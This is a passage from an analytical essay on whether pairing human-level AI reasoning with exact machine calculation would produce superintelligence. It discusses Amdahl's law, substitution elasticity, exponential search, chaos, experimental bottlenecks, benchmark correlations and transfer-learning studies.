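and a six-month project takes about three days. A tenfold lead in reasoning is not far-fetched, since language models already write about twenty times as fast as a person types. Anyone who uses Amdahl's law against the idea of a superhuman combined system has to answer this reply.

Almost all of the further gain, however, has to come from a faster reasoner. Infinitely fast calculation would raise the factor only from 63 to 67, while a reasoner that ran 20 times faster instead of 10 would raise it to about 120. The formula also measures only time, so finishing a mediocre six-month project in three days would not make it any better. A system could do 60 such projects in the same six months and keep the best, but it would need a verifier good enough to recognise which one that was.

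Most projects also involve waiting, which faster calculation and reasoning can't shorten. Suppose that calculation takes 85 per cent of the time, reasoning 10 per cent, and waiting for a delivery, a signature or a laboratory result 5 per cent. With the same speed-ups as before, the total factor falls from 63 to about 16, and it can never exceed 20, however fast calculation and reasoning become. Second Thoughts' essay *Intermediate Superintelligence* gives the examples of an assembly-line worker, who can't move faster than the line, and a customer support agent, who can't finish a conversation before the customer does.

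According to the essay, a better thinker may also need fewer steps, a gain that Amdahl's law leaves out. If a weak programmer's plan has twice as many steps as necessary and each step takes him twice as long, the project takes four times as long. On a large project with several layers of planning, the losses multiply further.

Fast calculation can sometimes make up for missing a shortcut. In one puzzle, two cyclists 20 miles apart ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. The slow way to find how far the fly travels is to work out the length of each leg (12 miles, then a fifth of that, then a fifth again) and add up the infinite series. The shortcut is to notice that the cyclists meet after one hour, in which the fly covers 15 miles. According to a well-known story, the mathematician John von Neumann gave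 the answer at once, and when somebody said he must know the trick, he replied that he had summed the series.

### Weak links

Calculation replaces insight completely in the fly puzzle, but replaces very little of it when a research institute decides which disease to study next. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. At σ = 0, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. When σ is above 1, enough of either input can make up for a lack of the other.

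If σ stays the same whatever the amounts, output follows the CES formula (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

*Y* = (*aC*<sup>*r*</sup> + (1 − *a*)*R*<sup>*r*</sup>)<sup>1/*r*</sup>, with *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *C* could be the amount of calculation, *R* the amount of reasoning, and *a* the weight of calculation in the task. When the degree of substitution σ is 0.5, *r* is −1 and the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(*a*/*C* + (1 − *a*)/*R*). Fixing *R* at 1 then gives Amdahl's law, which is therefore a special case of the CES formula.

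When σ is below 1, *r* is negative, so *C*<sup>*r*</sup> shrinks towards zero as *C* grows, and output approaches an upper limit of (1 − *a*)<sup>1/*r*</sup> times *R*. The table gives this limit when calculation and reasoning have equal weight and *R* is 1.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 1,000 times as much calculation | Output with unlimited calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
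| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |

When calculation and human-level reasoning substitute poorly for each other, the ceiling on output is a small multiple of the scarce input. The ceiling rises steeply as σ, the elasticity of substitution, approaches 1, and disappears at 1. The claim that calculation can never make up for human-level reasoning is therefore a claim about σ, which varies by task and is probably high for competition mathematics and low for negotiation.

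In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) applies the same idea to whole economies. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Jones notes that computers can invert matrices (tables of numbers) extremely fast, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He calls such tasks *weak links* because they limit the whole process, as the weakest link limits the strength of a chain. He thinks automating intelligence may well accelerate economic growth, but expects large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

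Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) estimates that, within individual tasks in the United States, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automation therefore helps mostly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes around half of past growth to automation. But the elasticity of substitution between tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model is well below one, so the tasks that people still do limit total output. Even infinite productivity in software would raise national output by only about 2 per cent, because software accounts for about 2 per cent of the economy. Amdahl's law gives the same result, since 1/(1 − 0.02) is about 1.02.

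In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti use the model to forecast output 4 per cent higher by 2040 and 19 per cent higher by 2060, though they describe these numbers as preliminary. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) finds the general reasoning persuasive, but Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) does not. The economists' fastest scenario has growth reaching 13 per cent a year by 2040, whereas Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent because he thinks automation will come earlier than they are willing to consider. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the wider disagreement to bottlenecks, which economists treat as serious constraints and AI researchers mostly don't.

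Both sides could accept the CES formula, but they disagree about how long the scarce input will stay scarce. In the economists' model, people do the tasks that hold output back, and the number of people grows slowly. In a combined system, the scarce input is machine reasoning, and the system's owners can buy more of it. Noah Smith makes this point on his blog, Noahpinion, comparing copies of an AI system to newly manufactured land in a crowded city. If *C* and *R* both grow a hundredfold, so does *Y*, whatever σ is. This argument works well for weak links in the economy, where a hundred more accountants can serve a hundred more firms, but less well for a single hard problem, because a hundred copies of a reasoner that can't see how to begin may all miss the same idea.

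### Searches that double with every variable

As some problems get larger, the work needed to solve them outgrows any realistic computer. One example is 3-SAT, which involves a row of on-off switches and a list of conditions. Each condition mentions at most three switches, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 17 is on". The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions. Many practical problems, from timetabling to circuit design, can be put in this form.

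Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. A machine that tests a billion settings a second needs about 13 days to go through every setting of 50 switches. A machine a million times faster can handle only 20 more switches in about the same time, because a million is roughly 2<sup>20</sup>. The worst-case time of the best practical methods grows by a factor of only about 1.3 per switch, so a million-fold speed-up lets them handle about 50 more switches.

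In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disputed the Exponential Time Hypothesis with new algorithms for 3-SAT. The hypothesis holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables *n*. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) accepts the refutations, although Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that experts brought together through the University of California San Diego were still examining them in late November. The new algorithms take time 2<sup>*f*</sup>, where *f* is roughly *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*). This exponent grows a little more slowly than *n*, which is enough to contradict the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues point out that a weaker assumption from 1990 remains plausible. It implies that no method can reduce the exponent to *n*<sup>0.9</sup>, or to *n* raised to any other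 fixed power below 1.

The difference is also far too small to use. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint written with Claude, calculates the problem size at which Anthropic's method would overtake the best existing ones. After improvements, and with as many conditions as variables, that size is about 2<sup>420</sup> conditions, while the observable universe contains about 2<sup>266</sup> atoms. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is 2<sup>8.6 billion</sup> variables. Majdoddin also proves that a family of similar algorithms can't overtake the best existing ones below about 2<sup>6000</sup> variables, so refining the details won't make them practical.

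In practice, people rarely need to search every possibility. Genewein and colleagues remark that more computing power alone is famously ineffective on problems of this kind, but that people often solve them with approximations and *heuristics*, rules of thumb that usually find a good answer. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long, which a delivery company could have used immediately. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 0.01% too long. They took another eleven months to prove that it was the shortest, and the whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine.

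Heuristics work well when a nearly right answer is nearly as good as a perfect one. They work poorly for finding an encryption key, because people design encryption so that a nearly correct key reveals nothing. Devising a good heuristic also takes reasoning. Helsgaun's computer tried the routes, but a person had worked out how it should choose among them, and a machine without that help would have to work out a good method itself.

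### Systems that magnify small errors

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the result. The weather is the usual example. If the error in a forecast starts at *e* and doubles every *d* days, it reaches the largest error that is still tolerable, *E*, after

*T* = *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*E*/*e*)

days. Suppose errors double once a day. Measurements 1,000 times as accurate then extend the forecast by about ten days, and measurements a million times as accurate by about twenty. Each further ten days costs another factor of 1,000. Faster and more exact calculation helps even less, because it reduces the rounding errors inside the forecast but not the errors in the thermometer readings.

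Human affairs may have a similar limit. Noahpinion quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that many real-world tasks have a large "irreducible error" and that people are already close to it. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In the same post, François Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where each improvement matters less once the ball is nearly round. If they are right, giving a human-level forecaster superhuman calculation would improve its forecasts only slightly.

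It is hard to know in advance whether people are so close to the limit. Chess provides some evidence for each side. The Second Thoughts essay notes that computers, given vast amounts of time to analyse the start of the game, mostly choose openings that people had already played for decades. Yet the best program beats the best human almost every time, so small improvements at each move add up to a large advantage by the end.

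A system can also use a chaotic process without predicting it exactly. Forecasters run the same simulation many times from slightly different starting points, and if it rains in 70 of 100 runs, they give a 70 per cent chance of rain. This takes a lot of calculation, and it gives a farmer most of the information he needs. A pilot flying through turbulence doesn't predict every gust, but keeps correcting the aircraft's course. A machine that measures and corrects a thousand times a second can control processes that nobody could forecast a minute ahead.

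More speculatively, Smith suggests that some parts of the world follow "cloud laws", regularities that are too complex to state as simple laws but are not chaotic. His only clear example is language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind it and made little progress, and then large models learned to write fluently without anyone finding the rules. If economies or plasmas behave in the same way, a machine with a vast working memory could predict or control them better than any person. The computer half of a combined system would then make a real contribution, though through memory and data handling rather than exact arithmetic.

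### Facts that nobody has measured

Logic can derive only what its premises already imply. A new drug may damage the liver in one patient in 500. If existing knowledge of chemistry and the human body doesn't settle whether it does, no deduction will, however fast or exact. Somebody has to give the drug to patients and observe them. If designing the trial and analysing the results take three months and the observation takes twelve, even infinitely fast thinking would only cut the total from fifteen months to twelve.

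In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to Bostrom's book, Sebastian Benthall models a reasoning agent as one that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. He argues that there are important limits to how much such an agent can improve its predictions by changing its own program, and that beyond a certain point it needs more data. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, makes the same argument less formally. He says a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster and better, but "it doesn't produce new facts". Genewein and colleagues, who are far more open to rapid progress, agree that even digital researchers running at superhuman speed would have to wait for their experiments.

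The speedup from faster calculation varies greatly from field to field. It can be large in mathematics, where people can know all the premises without knowing what follows from them. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would require deduction but no measurements. Engineering falls between mathematics and medicine. Car makers know enough about how steel bends to simulate many crashes before they crash a real car, but nobody knows enough about the liver to test a drug in the same way.

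Better reasoning can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 hypotheses is true. A researcher who tests them one at a time may need 999 experiments. If each experiment instead rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, ten are enough, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Calculation helps find the experiments that divide the hypotheses most evenly, but it does not shorten the experiments themselves. If each takes a year and must be chosen using the previous result, ten experiments take ten years. Running experiments in parallel saves time but requires more of them, as in the protein laboratory.

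Sometimes the missing facts exist but nobody has written them down. Smith describes the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chip-making machines. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. No single employee knows how the company achieves this, because the skill consists of countless small tricks that different people use, often without realising it. Smith imagines a factory that records its workers with cameras and sensors, and an AI system that combines the recordings and proposes small improvements. He points out that this would only take the ability to handle huge amounts of data quickly, not extraordinary intelligence. But many of the improvements would fail, and the factory would have to make more mirrors to find out which.

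### Evidence from software and AI research

Software development is a good test of these arguments, because language models took over much of its routine work early. Software companies already had computers, so the new element is the reasoner that writes the code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but that releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

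Amdahl's law could roughly explain such a gap. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and the whole process only 1.3 times as fast, coding must have taken about 36 per cent of the original time. Infinitely fast coding would then make the whole process only about 1.6 times as fast. The calculation assumes that both figures apply to the same projects and that more activity means faster progress, and either assumption may be wrong. For example, programmers may have used the extra code to make each release larger. Releases may also lag behind coding while companies reorganise their testing and planning.

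He and colleagues (2026) found that the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, doubled. Other programmers usually review each change before accepting it. The increase is a substantial gain, but it also doubles the reviewers' work unless machines do some of the reviewing. The count also gives a corrected spelling mistake the same weight as a new feature.

Research tests judgement more directly than routine programming does. Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, which would once have taken up much of a project, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' versions. Nearly all the work, measured by time, had become faster, but the agents' weak judgement left the results with little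 value. Two papers are a small sample, though, and the researchers may have preferred their own approach to the question.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration at the level of a whole laboratory. If AI had made part of the laboratory's work instantaneous, a total speed-up of less than two would mean that this part had taken less than half of the original time. The rest of the work includes choosing what to try and waiting for large training runs to finish. Better models may take over more of the choosing, but the training runs will still take time on the same scarce chips.

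## Whether skill at arithmetic and logic carries over to other tasks

Amdahl's law treats the parts of a task as separate, so it assumes that a machine that multiplies faster gets no better at choosing what to multiply. That assumption would be too pessimistic if skill at arithmetic and logic also made a system better at other tasks. Many people expect this because they see different skills occur together in humans; for example, a child who is quick at arithmetic usually reads well too.

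### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to have better memories and solve more spatial puzzles. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

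Psychologists summarise the pattern as a *general factor*, or *g*, which gives each person the one number that best predicts their results on all the tests. If every pair among *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, the simplest version of the method yields a factor that accounts for a share

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*

of all the differences in scores. With ten tests and an *r* of 0.45, that is about half. If the ten tests were unrelated, it would be a tenth. In real samples of people, *g* accounts for 40 to 50 per cent.

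A general factor doesn't prove that the brain contains one general ability. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes the factor, which is a statistical pattern, from a single cause behind it, and lists several theories that allow for the pattern without a single cause. In one of these, which Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916, each test draws on many small abilities. Suppose people have 100 unrelated, equally important skills, and each test uses 50 of them at random. Two tests then share about 25 skills, so their scores correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. Psychologists find correlations of about this size, although the example includes no general ability.

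The correlation between arithmetic and vocabulary describes differences between people, who all have the same kind of brain. If the correlation is 0.5, someone three standard deviations above average in arithmetic will typically be one and a half above average in vocabulary. The same formula would predict an enormous vocabulary for a pocket calculator, but a calculator has none, because its makers built it only for arithmetic, without whatever produces the correlation in people.

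Even in a human brain, practising one task may do little to improve performance on another. In 1980 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues described a student who had practised repeating random digits until he could recall 79 in a row, compared with about seven for most people. He could still recall only about six random letters.

*The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on the website The Technium, argues more broadly that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because no single scale ranks different kinds of minds. It calls the calculator "a genius in math" and points out that a squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns. That conclusion goes too far, because a machine that beat people at everything on a long list of tasks would be smarter however one weighted the tasks. But the squirrel example does show that an extraordinary ability can exist alongside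 ordinary ones.

### Chess and Moravec's paradox

Early AI researchers expected skill at chess to carry over to other tasks, perhaps because strong players are often clever in other ways. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

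IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them by features that apply only to chess, such as pawn placement and king safety. It couldn't play draughts or read text. DeepMind's AlphaZero came closer to generality twenty years later, when one learning method mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the network trained on chess couldn't play Go.

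Hans Moravec, who placed arithmetic among the abilities easiest for machines, observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He gave an evolutionary explanation for this pattern, which is now called Moravec's paradox. Natural selection has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people find it hard because they are not yet very good at it, so a machine needs only modest ability to overtake them.

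Arvind Narayanan objects that Moravec's paradox mostly reflects what AI researchers choose to work on. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, so the remaining tasks make it look as if whatever is easy for one is hard for the other. Language models also departed from the expected order by writing fluent essays before they could multiply reliably. The paradox is therefore a poor guide to which skills machines will acquire next, but it accurately describes about half a century in which machines became superhuman at arithmetic, draughts and chess without any of these skills carrying over to other tasks.

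### Why language models' scores rise together

A language model is a better candidate for this kind of carryover than a chess program, because a single network does sums, writes letters and answers questions about medicine. Ilić and Gignac compared 591 language models in the way psychologists compare people, using 12 tests that ranged from school mathematics to history and business ethics. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, well above the human figure. One general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the differences between models, and the test most closely tied to it was a set of mathematics questions.

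Other researchers have found much the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75 per cent of the differences among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, compared with 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category.

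Burnell and Hao (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, instead found three separate factors across 29 models and 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to the changing population of models and to sets of benchmarks too narrow to cover the full range of mental tasks. For example, the 12 tests that gave the 66 per cent figure included no spatial tests, and Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this may have inflated their general factor.

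None of these correlations shows that learning one skill improves another. A larger model usually learns from more text of every kind, so it gets better at arithmetic from the arithmetic in that text and at history from the history.

Differences in scale could make models' scores on different tests correlate strongly, even without any transfer between skills. Suppose a model's score on each test depends partly on its scale and partly on influences specific to that test. If scale contributes a variance *S* and the specific influences a variance *U*, any two tests correlate at *S*/(*S* + *U*). When *S* is three times *U*, the correlation is 0.75, almost exactly what Ilić and Gignac found.

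There is some evidence that scale works this way. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2026) argues that the general factor mostly reflects model size and disappears when a statistical method accounts for size separately. In Ilić and Gignac's data, however, the general factor correlates with size at only 0.54, so size explains about 29 per cent of its variance. Models of the same size can still differ in the amount and quality of their training text, and either difference could raise all their scores together.

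Release date also matters, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the differences among 19 models on five benchmarks. After he removed the general improvement over time, it still accounted for 77 per cent. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models and concluded that benchmarks are more closely related than the usual way of reporting scores implies. But it also found signs that some test questions depend on one another, which can make a general factor look stronger than it is.

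*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which Epoch AI published after the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025, describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers improve each one separately. The argument for superintelligence would be much stronger in the deep world, because better logic would come with better judgement.

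The analysis combines 39 benchmarks. Its largest component accounts for about half of the differences in scores, and a much smaller one separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Those models were then good at operating software and office tasks, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, though Epoch AI acknowledges that such training could still carry over well to other tasks.

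Tools may weaken the correlation, because a calculator raises some scores and not others. Krakauer found that, on four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92 per cent of the differences among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among those from September 2024 onwards. He links the drop to models that hand part of their reasoning to tools. But the later group contains only four models, so the drop could be due to chance.

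### Training on one skill and testing another

*Transfer* is an improvement on one kind of task that results from training on another. To separate it from the effects of scale, researchers train a copy of a model on, say, mathematics, then compare it with the original on programming or conversation. Size and earlier training can't explain a difference in performance, because both versions share them.

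In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 public models that various developers had trained to reason. Most of the models that did well at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields. Because the models differed in many ways, the researchers then trained a single one, Qwen3-14B, on about 47,000 mathematics problems by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions that reached correct answers. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when the final answer was right.

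| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
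| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both greatly improved the model's scores in competition mathematics. Reinforcement learning also improved every other score, but imitation made the model worse at programming and at all four tests that need little reasoning.

The likely reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens solutions the model could already produce and changes little else, whereas imitation shifts all of the model's writing towards another model's style. Huan and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a resignation email. In each reply, they counted the words and word fragments that the original model would have ranked differently, and found 14 after reinforcement learning and 158 after imitation. The model trained by imitation had learned to write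 long deliberations, with frequent uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which help with proofs but not with this kind of email.

The gains from reinforcement learning are less even than they look. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. This gives 29 per cent for the four tests that need little reasoning, but nearly nine tenths of that comes from CoQA, which asks questions about a short passage. The gains on the other three were 6.3, 0.8 and 5.0 points. A model of this size that scores 10 per cent on CoQA probably has trouble giving answers in the expected form, and training may have fixed that rather than improved its comprehension. The same may be true of planning, where the model started at 10.7 per cent.

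*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing formal logic. It used puzzles about an island where everyone is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. In one example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would be true, which is impossible. Zoey must therefore be a knave and Oliver a knight. A computer can generate any number of such puzzles and check the answers exactly.

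Training on fewer than 5,000 of these puzzles, each with three to seven people, raised a small model's average accuracy from 19 to 89 per cent. On puzzles with eight people, which the training did not include, accuracy rose from 1 to 67 per cent. The model's scores on two American mathematics competitions also rose, by 125 per cent on the harder one and 38 per cent on the easier. These are relative gains, so a 125 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 4 per cent to only 9 per cent.

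During training, the model's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 2,000, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, though the puzzles came with no examples of this. Xie and colleagues take the improvement in mathematics as a sign that it had learned abstract ways of solving problems. A more modest explanation is that it had learned to work longer and check its steps, which helps on any problem that has one right answer and enough information to find it. Logic puzzles and competition mathematics are both of this kind, so the skill carried over only to a similar type of problem.

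Training by imitation doesn't always make a model worse at other tasks. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, and a program could check each counterexample. The model's accuracy on a general set of mathematics problems rose from 13 to 55 per cent after imitation and to 65 per cent after reinforcement learning.

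### Writing, long projects and social judgement

Transfer from mathematics to programming is weak evidence for the argument, because answers in both fields are easy to check automatically and machines can already improve at each directly. Transfer to work that no program can check would be stronger evidence.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares models trained on different kinds of requests and rewards. One was trained on mathematics and rewarded for correct answers. Another was trained on ordinary chat requests, and a separate model scored its replies without seeing reference answers. Performance on tasks with checkable answers barely depended on which training a model received. The chat-trained model scored 79.2 on a standard set of mathematics problems and the mathematics-trained one 79.8, and both gained about 24 points in programming.

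Results on open-ended requests were very different. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares the quality of models' replies, the chat-trained model scored 77.0 and the mathematics-trained one 62.8, after adjustment for length and formatting. Getting better at mathematics had not made the model as good a writer or adviser as the chat-trained one. Mathematics training may also teach less mathematics than it appears to. If chat training raises mathematics scores almost as much, the model probably had most of the ability already and only needed to learn to use it.

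Something similar may explain a result on long projects. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training a model called Kimi K2.7 Code by reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks built by experts. The model improved on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points. On one that requires building software over many hours, it completed five of 20 projects instead of one. Comparing its work before and after training suggested that it had gained little new knowledge but had learned "a way of finishing work". This may also help with projects other than software, but the model still failed to complete 15 of the 20.

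The evidence that these skills carry over to social judgement is weaker. Psychologists use *theory of mind* to mean the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. In one classic test, a boy called Maxi puts away some chocolate, somebody moves it while he is out, and the test-taker must say where Maxi will look for it. Models may know that story from the internet, so researchers also write new ones. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that models trained to reason at length generally do no better on theory-of-mind tests than similar models without that training. For example, it compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model. R1's developers trained it largely by rewarding correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

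Longer reasoning sometimes made the answers worse. Part of the problem was the test format, because R1 did much better on one set of questions without the multiple-choice options. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) takes a more favourable view of reasoning. But predicting where Maxi will look is still a small part of dealing with people. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that neither larger models nor the standard ways of improving reasoning reliably improve strategic behaviour in social situations. It reports that models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly.

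Skills can also transfer from other tasks to mathematics. *MARO* (2026) reports that training in simulated social games improved models' mathematics and their ability to follow instructions, and that complex games helped more than simple ones. Gains on a broad test of knowledge were modest. If bargaining and bluffing can improve mathematics, what carries over is probably broader than logic. It may be a habit that is useful in many tasks, such as keeping track of several possibilities or considering what follows from each.

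### A calculator beside the model, or logic in its training

Giving a language model a calculator doesn't change the model itself, so no skill carries over to other tasks. The same is true of a proof assistant that only checks finished proofs. In the invented table of four domains, such tools raise the combined system's scores in arithmetic and logic to 1,000, but any gain in negotiation has to come from the calculations involved in negotiating.

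Training a model on logic changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so the effects can appear in tasks that involve no calculation. Proof assistants can supply the rewards for this training, so exact logic may help produce a better general reasoner even though a proof assistant has no general ability itself.

Improving a model's other skills through logic training departs from the original argument, in which a human-level reasoner relies on a computer for arithmetic and logic. If logic training made a model far better than people at negotiation, it would be because the reasoner itself had become superhuman. Experiments so far show little sign of that. A company that wanted its model to negotiate better would gain little from giving it a faster calculator. Training it on 5,000 logic puzzles might help, but probably less than training it on negotiation.

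## Whether people with computers already have the same advantage

A person with a laptop already combines human reasoning with a machine's exact arithmetic, formal logic, speed and memory. Billions of people own a computer of some kind, and accountants have had spreadsheets since around 1980, but none of these people is a general superintelligence. Human-level reasoning plus machine calculation is therefore not enough.

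People with computers may not stand out because everybody has the same tools. A hypothetical engineer in 1940 with the only modern laptop, and no internet connection, avoids that complication. She could calculate artillery tables faster than an office full of clerks and simulate a bridge before anyone built it. But she would be no better than before at settling a strike or judging a colleague's character. She would be superior in several fields, whereas the argument's fourth premise requires superiority in nearly all of them.

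Anyone who still accepts that premise has to explain what a machine reasoner would gain from a computer that the engineer doesn't.

### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

François Chollet made the objection in a series of posts in March 2026, which Noahpinion reproduces. He wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Intelligence in this sense is how efficiently a system turns experience into the ability to handle new situations, much as an engine's efficiency is how well it turns fuel into motion. No engine can exceed 100 per cent efficiency, and learning has similar limits. For example, no reasoner can be sure of finding the one true hypothesis among 1,000 with nine yes-or-no experiments, because nine answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

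Chollet thinks clever people are already fairly close to the bound. He grants that machines will have greater speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but says people can get most of these advantages through "externalized cognitive tools". He had been sceptical of runaway machine intelligence for years. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, answers an earlier essay of his. That dispute was mainly about self-improvement, whereas the 2026 posts apply directly to combined systems.

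Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view from the history of technology. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the view that it is something like a separate species. They point out that people today have much the same brains as people who lived before writing was invented, and can do more because of their knowledge and tools.

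In slides for a talk of the same title, Narayanan divides the limits on human performance into computational limits, intrinsic limits and limits of knowledge. A chess player can't examine enough positions, a computational limit that a faster machine can remove. Chance in an election is an intrinsic limit, and not knowing the effects of an untested drug is a limit of knowledge, so faster calculation helps little with either. Narayanan adds that most tasks aren't like chess. He and Kapoor predict that AI won't forecast elections meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated aids, which are harder to beat than a lone commentator.

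### Licklider's partnership and Otto's notebook

Long before laptops, Licklider argued for a close partnership between people and computers, which he called "man-computer symbiosis". He supported the argument with a record of his own working time, the source of the 85 per cent figure for preparatory work. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work between these steps. He described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices" whose brains do many things at once, and computers as fast and accurate but able to do only a few things at a time.

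Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what people then considered exclusively human. A study group for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would do little significant thinking alone before 1980. That left about 15 years to use the partnership, though he wrote that it might be 10 or 500.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in *The Extended Mind* (1998), arguing that a tool can be part of a person's mind. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was at that address even before he looked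 it up. They hold that a process people would count as thinking if it happened inside the head should also count as thinking when it happens outside.

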